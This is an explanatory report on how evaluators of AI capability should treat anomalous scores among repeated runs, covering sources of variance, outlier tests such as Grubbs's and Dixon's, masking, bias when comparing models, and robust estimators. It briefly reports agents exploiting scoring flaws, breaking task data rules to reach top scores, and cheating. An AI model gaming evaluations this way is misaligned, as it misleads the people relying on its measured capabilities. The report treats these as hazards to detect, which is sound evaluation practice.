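# Handling anomalous results in repeated AI capability evaluations: outlier rejection, robust estimation and mixture models

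## Repeated runs and anomalous scores

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do in some area, such as repairing software or answering graduate-level science questions. It consists of a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to the system, and a grader that scores the results. Governments and companies use these tests to compare models, decide whether to deploy one, and judge whether a model could help with dangerous work such as cyberattacks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to give a model each task several times. Repetition makes the result less uncertain and shows how much the answers vary.

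In this report, an attempt is one try by a model at one task, and a run is one complete pass through the evaluation, giving one overall score. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an attempt a trial, and some benchmark papers call it a run.

When an evaluator repeats a run under the same settings, the scores usually fall close together, but sometimes one is anomalous, meaning it lies far from the rest. The cause may be a crashed server, a scoring flaw that the model exploited, or the model doing something it can do but rarely does, and the evaluator can't tell which from the score alone. A run is contaminated if something other than the process under test produced its score, as with the crashed server. Not every anomalous score comes from a contaminated run, and contamination can go unnoticed when the score is close to the others.

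### Why the same settings give different scores

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory every run should be identical.

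A model can give different outputs for the same prompt even when it always picks the most likely token. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations, which changes with the hardware and with the other requests that a provider processes in the same batch. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the model picks.

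One changed token may not matter in a short answer, but it can matter a great deal for an agent, a model that works through many steps with tools such as a command line, because everything the agent writes becomes part of the input for its next step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts by Qwen3-32B at the same programming task, both at temperature 0, that agreed for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one attempt began searching for a particular piece of code and the other began checking the source code more generally. The first looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task. For another model, DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference between two attempts came at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0, so the lower setting delayed the split but did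 not prevent it.

An agent's surroundings can also change between runs. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, list unstable responses from outside services, rate limits, timeouts, and graders that match answers loosely. A company that hosts a model can change its serving software or send requests to different machines between runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, pinned agent versions and model names but still could not hold these conditions constant. Computing resources affect scores too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on one coding benchmark between the setups with the most and least resources.

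### Summarising ten runs

Suppose an evaluator runs the same test ten times. Nine runs score 62, 64, 61, 63, 65, 62, 64, 63 and 61 percent. The tenth scores 35 percent in one version of the example and 90 percent in another.

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of scores. The median is the middle score when the scores are in order, or the average of the two middle scores if there is an even number of them. The standard deviation describes how far a typical score lies from the mean. To calculate it, one subtracts the mean from each score, squares the differences, adds them up, divides by one less than the number of scores, and takes the square root. For the nine ordinary runs, the squares add up to 15.6; dividing by 8 gives 1.94, whose square root is 1.4.

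The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. It estimates how far the mean of that many runs typically falls from the mean of an endless series of runs. For the nine runs, it is 1.4 divided by 3, or about 0.5. Researchers often report uncertainty as a 95% interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but with only nine or ten runs the multiplier should be about 2.3.

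| Scores | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary runs | 62.8 | 63 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| The nine and 35 | 60.0 | 62.5 | 8.9 | 2.8 |
| The nine and 90 | 65.5 | 63 | 8.7 | 2.8 |

Including the 35 lowers the mean below all nine ordinary scores, while including the 90 instead raises it above them. The median hardly changes in either case. The standard deviation grows about sixfold, so an evaluator who includes the tenth run reports a different and much less certain result.

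Published AI evaluations rarely included such figures until recently. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) proposed reporting every score with its standard error, but calculated it slightly differently from the method above. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions, and computes the standard error across questions. For pass-or-fail scoring the formula is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. With this formula, even a single run gives a standard error, which is 2.2 percentage points for a score of 63% on 500 questions.

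Miller also recommended answering each question several times. In a worked example with question difficulty spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four cut it by half. No number of answers can remove more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) later measured the two sources of noise separately across many benchmarks and found that, when two models answer the same questions, re-answering typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), invited comments on draft practices until the end of March 2026. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces a report on how to analyse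 benchmark results and quantify their uncertainty.

All ten runs use the same questions, so whatever made the tenth run's score anomalous happened during the run or in its grading. The score should therefore be compared with the ordinary variation between runs, not with the variation that comes from the choice of questions.

### How large ordinary variation is

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus made the most extensive measurement for coding agents. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project and automated tests check the fix. They tested three models, each in two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools and pass messages back and forth) and at two temperatures, for a total of twelve configurations. Ten runs of each configuration produced 60,000 trajectories, each a complete record of one attempt at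 a task.

Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reliably reduce the spread. In one scaffold, the standard deviation for Qwen3-32B rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. For DeepSWE-preview in the same scaffold, the spread stayed the same while the average score dropped from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller had advised against lowering the temperature to suppress noise because it changes the behaviour under test, as the 11-point drop illustrates.

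One configuration, the model Devstral-2 in a simple scaffold, closely resembles the nine ordinary runs of the example. Its runs had a mean of 63.5% and a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and ranged from 61.8% to 65.0%. A tenth run at 35% or 90% would lie about 27 or 28 points from the mean of the other nine, more than four times the widest gap between any two runs of the same configuration in the study.

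More recent models vary on a similar scale. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), five runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 computer-use tasks averaged 90.82% with a standard deviation of 1.79 points. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of GLM-5.1 averaged 67.28 on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 0.94. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents make scientific programs run faster, found more variation, with 2.5 points for one agent and 4.4 for another. It also rescored the same finished programs without any new work from the models. The overall score still moved by about 1.5 points, so some of the variation between runs comes from the measurement.

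These figures are small because most tasks come out the same way each time. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on 42 of the 50 computer-use tasks in all five runs, on six in none, and on two in only some. GLM-5.1 was less consistent, and its result changed between runs on 16 of 32 test scenarios. Ordinary variation comes from borderline tasks like these, and their changes partly cancel out. For a run on a 500-task benchmark to fall from 63% to 35%, about 140 tasks that the model usually solves would have to fail in the same run. That many independent failures are hardly credible. A common cause is much more likely, though the arithmetic doesn't identify it.

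Even ordinary variation between runs can mislead an evaluator who runs a test only once. *Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports three runs of eight models on 105 mathematics problems. In 10 of 12 comparisons, a single-run ranking reversed the order of at least one pair of models relative to the three-run majority, and a second run removed about 83% of these reversals. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) reports 30 runs of each configuration. On one benchmark, the best reasoning strategy beat its closest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs about nine runs of each system to reliably detect a 2-percentage-point difference, and 36 to detect a 1-point difference.

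Runs cost money, so ten is already a lot, and with ten runs each score has a weight of one tenth in the mean. The score of 35 in the example shifts the mean by 2.8 points, about the size of the improvements reported in many papers.

### Where an anomaly can appear

Each of the ten scores in the example is a percentage, averaged over many tasks. Anomalies can also occur among repeated attempts at a single task. If the grader records only pass or fail, a lone success among failures can stand out, but no attempt can lie far from the others in the usual sense, which is an obstacle for several of the methods below.

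Suppose a model solves a task once in ten attempts. Its average success rate is 10%. Evaluators often want a different quantity, pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Given m recorded attempts with c successes, the estimate for a task is

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no success at all. With one success in ten, pass@1 is 10%, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%, and pass@10 is 100%. Remove the one success and all three become zero.

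A stricter measure, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. For Devstral-2 in the simple scaffold, Bjarnason and colleagues report 63.5% for pass@1, 76.2% for pass@5 and 49.1% for pass^5, all from the same attempts. Which number is right depends on what the evaluation is meant to estimate.

Valid runs can lie much further apart when scores have no natural ceiling. On one task in *Accelerate Bench*, three runs of GPT-6 Astra made a program between 28.9 and 36.7 times as fast. The benchmark's main score is the share of running time saved, which ranges only from 96.5% to 97.3% for the same runs. Whether a result looks extreme may therefore depend on the scale used.

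Large gaps can also reflect real discoveries. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), success on one problem depended on a non-obvious way to restate the training objective, which the agent found in only two of four runs. By contrast, when Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran agents 312 times to improve a program that predicts flight delays, the seven highest scores all came from runs that had broken the task's data rules.

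### Four ways to treat the tenth run

Outlier rejection removes the 35 or the 90 and reports the mean of the other nine scores, 62.8. A robust estimator, such as the median, uses all ten scores but limits how far a minority of extreme ones can move the result. A mixture model treats each score as coming from either the process under test or a faulty one, and weights the tenth run by the estimated probability that it came from the process under test. An evaluator can also give the tenth run the same weight as the others, report a mean of 60.0 with the 35 or 65.5 with the 90, and perhaps treat that run as the main finding.

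## The case for discarding the anomalous run

Suppose the server running the model's code crashed just after the halfway point of the tenth run, and the grader marked every later task as a failure. A model that solves 63% of its tasks would then score about 35%. That score depends mainly on when the server crashed, so averaging it with the other nine would let the crash distort the estimate of the model's ability. Anscombe and Guttman (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, took the same view of any reading known to come from a gross error: "The act of observation would have failed; there would be nothing to report."

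Discarding a run also loses little precision. With a standard deviation of 1.4 points, losing one good run out of ten at random raises the standard error from 0.44 to 0.47, whereas keeping the crashed run moves the mean by 2.8 points. The evaluator can then report an ordinary mean and interval for the nine remaining scores. If the report states that one run scored 35 and explains why the evaluator left it out, readers can check the decision and recompute the mean with that run included if they disagree.

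### Known faults and suspicious scores

All of this assumes that the evaluator knows about the crash. In *Procedures for Detecting Outlying Observations in Samples*, Frank Grubbs (1974) advises an experimenter who believes that something went badly wrong with the procedure to discard the result without a statistical test, whether or not it agrees with the rest. When the only evidence of a fault is the odd value itself, he recommends caution. A test can then help, but an experimenter who finds no abnormal conditions should at least report the value and how much the analysis relied on it. NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers* likewise warns against deleting a point without careful consideration if there is no reason to think it is wrong.

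The two kinds of rejection can remove different data. *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993) gives an invented sample of 20 measurements, of which 19 lie between 7.36 and 7.92 and one is 17.64. In the example, investigators then find that a wrongly set instrument produced the 17.64 and three other readings that look normal. Checking the instrument would therefore catch three faulty readings that a test on the values would miss.

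An evaluator who finds that a crash caused the score of 35 should therefore check the other nine runs for crashes too. Investigating only the surprising scores leaves less visible faults in the data, and investigating only the disappointing ones is worse because it removes faults that lowered the average and keeps those that raised it.

If the evaluator finds nothing unusual in the logs, the score is the only evidence. The argument for discarding the run is then that ordinary variation would almost never produce a score so far from the others, so something else probably caused it.

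### Rejection rules from Peirce to Grubbs

Astronomers were arguing about whether to discard outliers in the nineteenth century. Anscombe and Guttman quote the German astronomer Friedrich Bessel, who wrote in 1838 that he had never rejected an observation merely for lying far from the rest, because only treating all observations strictly equally could keep his results from being arbitrary. In 1852 the American Benjamin Peirce published the first rejection rule derived from probability theory, and William Chauvenet followed with a simpler one in 1863. Chauvenet's rule discards an observation if the expected number of observations at least that extreme, in a sample of the same size from a normal distribution (a bell curve), is less than one half. For ten observations the limit is 1.96 standard deviations from the mean. Anscombe and Guttman estimate, very roughly, that Peirce's and Chauvenet's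 rules each reject at least one observation from half of all samples in which nothing is wrong.

T. W. Wright proposed a much more lenient limit in 1884, equal to 3.37 standard deviations, which rejects only about one good observation in a thousand. These early rules generally treated the true standard deviation as known. In 1935 William Thompson worked out the probabilities for the more common case in which the experimenter must estimate it from the same few observations. Grubbs's *Sample Criteria for Testing Outlying Observations* (1950) supplied tables for testing the most extreme value in samples of up to 25. Wilfrid Dixon's 1951 test replaced the standard deviation with a ratio of gaps between scores, which was easy to calculate by hand. According to the Royal Society of Chemistry's guide *Using the Grubbs and Cochran tests to identify outliers* (2015), Grubbs's test has since replaced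 Dixon's as the recommended method.

Most modern rules allow at most a 5% chance of rejecting anything from a clean sample. Anscombe and Guttman complained that nobody had explained the choice of 5%. They compared a rejection rule to a fire insurance policy, in which the premium is the precision lost when all the data are good and the protection is the error avoided when some are bad. Anyone choosing a rule should consider both. For a large sample with a known standard deviation, a premium of 2%, measured as an increase in the variance of the estimate, gives a rejection limit of 3.14 standard deviations. Wright's limit of 3.37 corresponds to a premium of 1%.

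### Grubbs's test on the ten runs

Grubbs's test measures how far the most extreme score lies from the mean, in standard deviations:

G = |extreme score − mean| / standard deviation

Both the mean and the standard deviation include the suspect score. In the version of the example where that score is 35, the ten runs have a mean of 60.0 and a standard deviation of 8.9. The score is 25 below the mean, so G is 25 / 8.9, or 2.81.

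The evaluator compares G with a critical value, which the most extreme of ten scores from a single normal distribution would exceed only 5% of the time. For n runs it is

critical value = ((n − 1)/√n) × √(t² / (n − 2 + t²))

where t comes from Student's t distribution, a relative of the normal distribution that allows for having estimated the standard deviation from a small sample. With ten runs the distribution has n − 2 = 8 degrees of freedom, and t is the value that it exceeds with probability 0.05/(2 × 10), or 0.0025. The division by 20 allows for the fact that any of the ten scores could have been the extreme one, in either direction. This gives t = 3.83 and a critical value of 2.29.

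Since 2.81 is larger than 2.29, the evaluator rejects the run. G even exceeds 2.61, a threshold that a low score would exceed by chance in only one in a thousand clean samples. In the other version of the example, the score of 90 gives 24.5/8.7, also 2.81, so the evaluator rejects that run too. With the same nine ordinary runs, the evaluator would reject any tenth score of 57 or lower, or of 69 or higher.

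Dixon's test also rejects the anomalous run. For a low score among ten, it divides the gap between the two lowest scores by the distance from the lowest to the second highest. Here that is 26/29, or 0.90, well above the 5% critical value of 0.48. The two tests can give different results in closer cases. Grubbs applied both to ten measurements of the strength of copper wire and found that his test rejected the highest value while Dixon's narrowly did not.

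Failing the test means that the ten scores are unlikely to have come from one normal distribution. Either a different process produced the 35, or a single process produced all ten scores and its distribution isn't normal. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the second is correct, Anscombe and Guttman still allow the analyst to leave the 35 out of the average, but insist that the analyst report it in the summary.

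An outlier test at the 5% level also discards a good run from one in twenty clean sets of ten runs. An evaluator who tests ten models, all with clean data, has about a 40% chance of discarding at least one good run.

### The gain in precision may be false

Rejecting the 35 cuts the standard error from 2.8 to about 0.5. The 95% interval shrinks from 53.6–66.4 to 61.7–63.9.

If the server crashed, the narrow interval is the right one, because it describes how the model scores when the test works. But if the model really does collapse in one run out of ten, perhaps because it settles on a bad strategy early and never recovers, its long-run average is 0.9 × 62.8 + 0.1 × 35, or 60.0, which lies outside the narrow interval but inside the wide one. The width of that interval reflects real uncertainty about how often the model collapses, since one collapse in ten runs is compatible with a true rate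 of anything from about 0.3% to 45%.

An estimate can look more precise than it is even without such dramatic failures. Suppose nothing went wrong, but the model had a poor run and the tenth score is 57. G is then 2.31, just over the limit. Rejecting the 57 lowers the standard error from 0.7 to 0.5 by removing variation that will return in the next batch of runs.

Fonnesu and Kuczewski (2019), in *Doubts on the efficacy of outliers correction methods*, measured this effect by simulation. They drew samples containing only genuine values, selected those in which a rejection rule still flagged an outlier, and compared the estimates before and after correction. They tried six common methods, including Grubbs's test and limits of two and three standard deviations. For normally distributed data, removing the flagged values never improved the average estimate of the mean or the standard deviation.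 It usually made both worse, especially in samples of fewer than 50. The least harmful correction moved the flagged value to two standard deviations from the mean instead of removing it.

These results are a warning about clean data only, since Fonnesu and Kuczewski accept that the same corrections help when a sample contains foreign values. But an evaluator looking at one set of ten scores does not know which kind of sample it is. Fonnesu and Kuczewski also found that the methods that protected best against bad data did the most damage to good data.

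Analysts can partly correct the overconfidence. If a rule removes every score beyond certain limits, the remaining scores come from a distribution with its ends cut off, and an analyst can account for this in the calculation. *Truncating the Likelihood Allows Outlier Exclusion Without Overestimating the Evidence* does so for a Bayesian comparison of two groups, where ordinary exclusion can overstate the evidence for a difference. Discarding is attractive partly because it is simple, and the correction makes it less simple.

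### A ceiling in small samples

Many people use a simpler rule than Grubbs's and discard any result more than three standard deviations from the mean. With ten runs, no result can be that far from the mean, so the rule never discards anything.

An extreme score inflates the standard deviation used to judge it. Suppose nine runs have identical scores and the tenth lies D points away. The tenth score pulls the mean towards itself by D/10, so it ends up 0.9D from the mean. The standard deviation is D/√10, or about 0.316D. The tenth score is therefore about 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, whether D is 10 points or 60. In 1988 Shiffler showed that, in any sample of n values, the largest cannot lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations above the mean. By symmetry, the same limit applies to the smallest.

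| Number of runs | Largest possible distance from the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 2.85 |
| 11 | 3.02 |
| 14 | 3.47 |
| 18 | 4.01 |

If the evaluator estimates the standard deviation from the same runs being tested, a limit of three standard deviations can reject a run only when there are at least 11 runs, and Wright's limit of 3.37 only when there are at least 14. Even with 11 runs, the other ten would have to be almost identical. In Fonnesu and Kuczewski's simulations, the three-standard-deviation rule flagged nothing in samples of 11 or fewer.

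Grubbs's critical values take the ceiling into account, so the test can reject the 35 at 2.81. With very few runs, though, even a properly calibrated test becomes useless. Anscombe and Guttman worked out a rule for three observations, with a premium of 2%, that rejects an extreme value only if it is more than 82 times as far from the middle value as the other extreme is. If two runs score 62% and 63%, the third would have to fall below −20% or rise above 145% to be rejected. Anscombe and Guttman called the rule "utterly useless and absurd". AI evaluators often run each model only three times, and they cannot sensibly reject one of those runs on its score alone.

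### When two bad runs hide each other

Now suppose that two of the ten runs score 35, the second replacing one of the 61s. The mean falls to 57.4, the standard deviation rises to 11.9, and each 35 lies 22.4 points from the mean. G is 1.89, well below the limit of 2.29, so the evaluator rejects neither run, an effect statisticians call masking. Chauvenet's much stricter limit of 1.96 would also keep both scores. Dixon's ratio is zero because there is no gap between the two lowest scores.

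The test would miss the two bad runs even if both had scored 0, which would lower the mean to 50.4, more than 12 points below the typical run. Pearson and Chandra Sekar (1936), in *The Efficiency of Statistical Tools and a Criterion for the Rejection of Outlying Observations*, calculated how large the ratio can become when two extreme values lie together. In Grubbs's units, the maximum for two equal outliers among ten is 1.90. They also drew up five small samples that clearly seemed to contain outliers, and Thompson's test, which uses the same ratio, detected outliers in only one of them. At the significance level they used, Thompson's test could not reject more than one observation from a sample smaller than 11, or more than two from a sample smaller than 22.

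Two faulty runs in ten need not be rare. If each run independently has a 5% chance of being faulty, the chance that two or more of the ten are faulty is about 9%. If each run has a 10% chance, it is about 26%. A problem with a shared server could also affect several runs at once.

Some tests can detect a pair of outliers. One devised by Grubbs compares the sum of squared deviations from the mean with and without the two lowest scores. In the example, the sum is 1,266 with them and 12 without, a ratio of 0.009. A small ratio is suspicious in this test, and 0.009 is far below the 5% critical value of 0.23, so the evaluator rejects both runs. The generalized extreme Studentized deviate test, described by NIST, requires the evaluator to state in advance the largest number of outliers that might be present. The evaluator then removes the most extreme score, recalculates, and continues up to that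 number even if the early results look harmless. In the example, the test statistic is 1.89 at the start and 2.64 after one of the 35s is removed. The second value exceeds its critical value of 2.22, so the test identifies both 35s as outliers.

But these tests work best when the evaluator knows what kind of outlier to look for. A test for two low outliers is no use when one outlier is low and the other is high. Pearson and Chandra Sekar compared the statistician to a carpenter who is called to an unknown job and can bring only one tool.

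A standard deviation from earlier runs is a better option when one is available. Bad scores in the new batch cannot inflate it, so it avoids both the ceiling and masking by inflation. If earlier runs of the same model had given a standard deviation of 1.1 points, as ten runs of Devstral-2 did, the two scores of 35 would lie 20 standard deviations from the mean. The evaluator should still remove one run at a time and recalculate the mean. Even a single 35 would pull the mean down to 60.0, and a limit of three standard deviations, or 3.3 points, would then also exclude the ordinary runs that scored 64, 64 and 65.

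Frank Hampel, a founder of robust statistics, analysed the problem more generally in 1985. He treated "reject the outliers, then take the mean" as a single estimation method and measured its resistance to bad data by its breakdown point, the share of bad data that can drive an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. Summarising the results in *Robust statistics* (2001), he reported that some published rules can't reject even one distant outlier among 20 observations, and that Grubbs's rule can barely detect one among ten. This is consistent with the example, in which the test works with one bad run but fails with two.

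Hampel accepted that a good rejection rule is a workable way to prevent disasters. One such rule measures each score's distance from the median in units of the median absolute deviation, which is the median of those distances. A few bad runs hardly change either figure. With two scores of 35, the median is 62.5 and the median absolute deviation is 1.5, so the bad runs lie about 18 units from the median and no other run lies more than two. But Hampel found that even good rejection rules typically lose at least 10 to 20% in efficiency compared with the better robust estimators, roughly like throwing away that share of the data. A small study of five statisticians who rejected outliers by eye showed a similar loss. The Royal Society of Chemistry's Analytical Methods Committee opposed rejection in its 1989 guide, *Robust Statistics: How Not to Reject Outliers*.

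### Removing runs when comparing models

Evaluators usually want to know whether one model beats another, and discarding runs can create false differences between models. Most of the evidence for this comes from psychology, where researchers often remove outliers before comparing groups of people.

Bakker and Wicherts (2014), in *Outlier removal, sum scores, and the inflation of the type I error*, simulated comparisons between two groups with no true difference, using both artificial and real psychological data. A standard significance test at the 5% level should give a false positive in 5% of such comparisons. When the scores came from a short, difficult test, removing every score more than two standard deviations from the mean raised the false positive rate above 20%. Inflation was especially severe when the simulated researchers could change the cutoff after seeing how it affected the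 result. A small benchmark on which a model solves only a few tasks resembles a short, difficult test, because both produce counts of successes that cluster near the bottom of the scale.

In *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, André (2021) examined whether researchers set outlier limits separately within each group or use one limit for all the data. A survey of recent papers in one psychology journal found both practices in wide use. In simulated experiments and a reanalysis of existing data, removing outliers within each group produced false-positive rates of up to 43%. Trimming each group around its own mean makes both groups look more consistent than they are, so a chance difference between the means appears larger relative to the noise. André therefore recommended procedures blind to the hypothesis, such as a single limit for all groups.

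André warns against removing anomalous runs separately for each AI model, but pooling the models' runs to look for anomalies works badly when the models really do differ. Suppose a second model has ten ordinary runs with a mean of 42.8. Together with the first model's ten runs, including the 35, they have a mean of 51.4 and a standard deviation of 10.8. The 35 is the lowest of the twenty scores, but it no longer looks unusual because it is only 1.5 standard deviations below the mean.

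Karch (2024), in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, showed that applying a common limit to both groups also distorts the comparison between them. His simulations closely followed André's, except that one group scored higher than the other. The common limit mostly removes low scores from the weaker group and high scores from the stronger one, which brings the two means closer. In one typical case, with normal data and a limit of two standard deviations, it shrank the estimated difference by 18%, and only 56% of the supposed 95% intervals contained the true value. Without removal, the intervals contained the true value as often as they should.

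Karch then gave the groups equal means but gave one group four times the variance of the other. The false positive rate rose only slightly for normal data, but it reached 61% for strongly skewed data with 250 observations and a limit of three standard deviations. AI systems can differ this much in variability. Among the coding-agent configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the most variable had more than six times the variance of the steadiest.

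Another reply to André, *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, defends setting exclusion limits within each group when a common limit would worsen selection bias. The right choice depends on how the bad data arose, and an evaluator with an unexplained result of 35 does not know that.

Karch's results may not fully carry over to a comparison based on ten runs per model, because the simulated groups had at least 50 observations and the highest error rates came from skewed data or from tight limits, which remove more scores. With ten normally distributed runs, a limit of two standard deviations removes at least one run from nearly a quarter of clean sets, while Grubbs's test at the 5% level does so in one in twenty. Two clean sets therefore have about a 10% chance of losing a run to Grubbs's test, so using it can raise the false-positive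 rate of a comparison from 5% to at most about 15%. That is still up to three times the nominal rate, which matters to an evaluator who compares many pairs of models.

### Fixing the rule in advance

Evaluators should write down the rule for discarding runs before the first run. Otherwise they can try the analysis both ways. If a rival model averages 61.5, the model in the example loses with the 35 included and wins without it, and an evaluator who prefers one result will find a reason to choose the analysis that produces it. Iglewicz and Hoaglin hold that any rule for discarding data must be formal and conservative, though a much looser rule is fine for deciding which results to investigate.

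Readers often cannot tell what researchers have removed. In *Outlier Removal and the Relation with Reporting Errors and Quality of Psychological Research*, Bakker and Wicherts (2014) found that in 41% of articles that reported no exclusions, the stated sample size didn't match the degrees of freedom in the statistical tests, which depend on the number of observations analysed. Missing data could explain some of the mismatches. They found no sign that articles reporting outlier removal had weaker evidence than those that didn't, but undisclosed removals in the second group may have hidden a difference.

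A fixed rule, such as "discard anything that fails Grubbs's test", prevents the extra inflation that Bakker and Wicherts found when researchers moved the limit, but it doesn't prevent the errors that come from selecting scores by their size. Those errors appeared in the simulations by André, Karch, and Fonnesu and Kuczewski, even though a computer applied each rule mechanically.

Discarding runs because of faults rather than scores avoids most of that damage. Before testing begins, the evaluator lists the events that invalidate a run, such as a server crash, a missing task file or a grader that failed to start. Someone who sees the logs, but not the scores or the names of the models, then checks every run against the list. Karch's objection doesn't apply here, because he also recommends correcting or deleting values that are clearly erroneous. The faults must still be equally likely for every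 model. If a slow model hits a time limit more often than a fast one, discarding those runs favours the slow model, even if the person checking the logs can't see scores or names. Runs in which a model cheated need a separate rule, because the model itself caused the problem.

The rule should also cover what happens after a rejection. One option Grubbs gives is to take another observation. An evaluator would do this by repeating the run under the same conditions and accepting the new score, whatever it is. If the logs show no listed fault, an evaluator who still wants to drop the 35 can report the nine-run mean of 62.8 alongside the ten-run mean of 60.0.

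## The case for keeping the run but limiting its influence

With Grubbs's test, an evaluator either keeps a run or drops it, and near the cutoff a small change in the score reverses the decision. Suppose the tenth run scores 58. It passes the test, and the ten runs average 62.3. If it scores 57 instead, it fails and the evaluator drops it, so the lower score raises the average to 62.8, the mean of the other nine runs. A robust estimator avoids this jump because it keeps all ten scores and limits how far any one of them can move the result.

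The Analytical Methods Committee made this argument to chemists in 1989. Its main example is 24 measurements of copper in wholemeal flour. Most lie between 2.2 and 3.8 micrograms per gram, but one is 28.95, perhaps 2.895 with a misplaced decimal point. Standard outlier tests reject the 28.95 and then the next highest value, 5.28. If the second value had been 4.77, the tests would have kept it, and the variance of the remaining measurements would have been more than a third larger.

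The Committee's preferred robust estimate for the copper data is 3.2. Every value above about 4.2 has the same effect on it, so nobody has to decide whether 5.28 is an outlier. The estimate would also stay the same if the highest value were 289.5, whereas the mean would rise from 4.3 to 15.1.

The Committee described this estimate as the average of the "reliable" observations, which makes sense only if most of the observations are reliable. It accepted that the outliers are sometimes the only valid observations, but held that no statistical procedure can produce a valid estimate from such a trial.

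### Huber's contamination model

In 1964 the Swiss statistician Peter Huber set out a model of the data that a robust estimator should withstand:

(1 − ε)F + εG

F is the distribution of scores from runs that work properly, and G is the distribution from contaminated runs. Each run's score comes from G with probability ε, the contamination fraction, and otherwise from F. Huber took F to be normal, or close to it, and assumed almost nothing about G. The evaluator doesn't need to know which scores came from G.

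The mean of the mixture is (1 − ε) times the mean of F plus ε times the mean of G. If ordinary runs average 62.8, contaminated runs average 35 and ε is 10%, the mixture's mean is 60.0. More runs don't help an evaluator who wants to estimate the 62.8, because they only narrow the confidence interval around 60.0.

The median of the mixture stays much closer to the centre of the ordinary scores than the mean does. If all the contaminated scores lie below the ordinary ones, they fill the bottom 10% of the distribution, so the median is the point below which 0.4/0.9, or 44%, of the ordinary scores fall. If the ordinary scores are normally distributed, this point is 0.14 standard deviations below their centre, or 0.2 points in the example. The median is the same whether the contaminated runs score 35 or 0.

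How much protection an evaluator needs depends on the size of ε. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, collected estimates of how often gross errors occur in practice. The estimates were about 10% for engineering data, from less than 1% to 20% for industrial data, and 8 to 12% in a spot check of medical data at a clinic. Hampel concluded that rates of 5 to 10% are the norm. Many of these errors came from people misreading instruments or miscopying numbers, so the figures are a poor guide to how often an AI evaluation fails.

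### Median, trimmed mean and winsorised mean

Robust estimators differ in how much contamination they tolerate and how much precision they give up. The breakdown point measures tolerance as the smallest share of bad data that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. Efficiency measures precision on clean, normally distributed data as the variance of the mean divided by the variance of the estimator. An estimator with 80% efficiency needs ten runs to match the precision of the mean of eight runs.

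In theory, a single bad value can move the mean any distance. Percentage scores limit this effect, and even a tenth run that scored 0 would lower the mean only from 62.8 to 56.5. For such scores it is easier to count how many bad runs the data can contain before the estimate starts to track their scores.

The median of ten runs can withstand four bad runs at the same end, because both middle scores are still good, but it can't withstand five. Its breakdown point is therefore 50%, the highest possible for an estimator of this kind. Its efficiency relative to the mean is about 64% in large samples and 72% with ten runs, so the median of ten good runs is about as precise as the mean of seven.

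To calculate a 20% trimmed mean, the evaluator sorts the ten scores, removes the two lowest and the two highest, and averages the rest. With the 35 in the example, the remaining scores are 61, 62, 62, 63, 63 and 64, which average 62.5. With the 90 instead, they are 62, 62, 63, 63, 64 and 64, which average 63.0. Unlike a rejection rule, trimming removes the same number of scores from every set, even when none looks odd. It removes two bad runs at the same end, but a third would stay in the average. The trimmed mean's efficiency is about 87% in large samples.

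A winsorised mean replaces the extreme scores with less extreme ones instead of removing them. At 20%, the evaluator changes the two lowest scores to the third lowest and the two highest to the third highest, then averages all ten. With the 35 in the data, the two lowest scores become 61, the two highest become 64, and the mean is again 62.5. With the 90, it is 63.0. The 20% winsorised mean tolerates as many bad runs as the trimmed mean and is more efficient, at about 91%. However, the third-lowest and third-highest scores count three times each, so an error in either matters more.

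Statisticians disagree about how much to trim, recommending anywhere from about 5% to 25% at each end. *Robust Estimation of Location* (1967) reports that the best trimmed mean keeps at least 82% efficiency for distributions ranging from the normal to the Cauchy. Extreme values are so common in the Cauchy distribution that the ordinary mean does not converge as the sample grows.

### Huber's estimator, step by step

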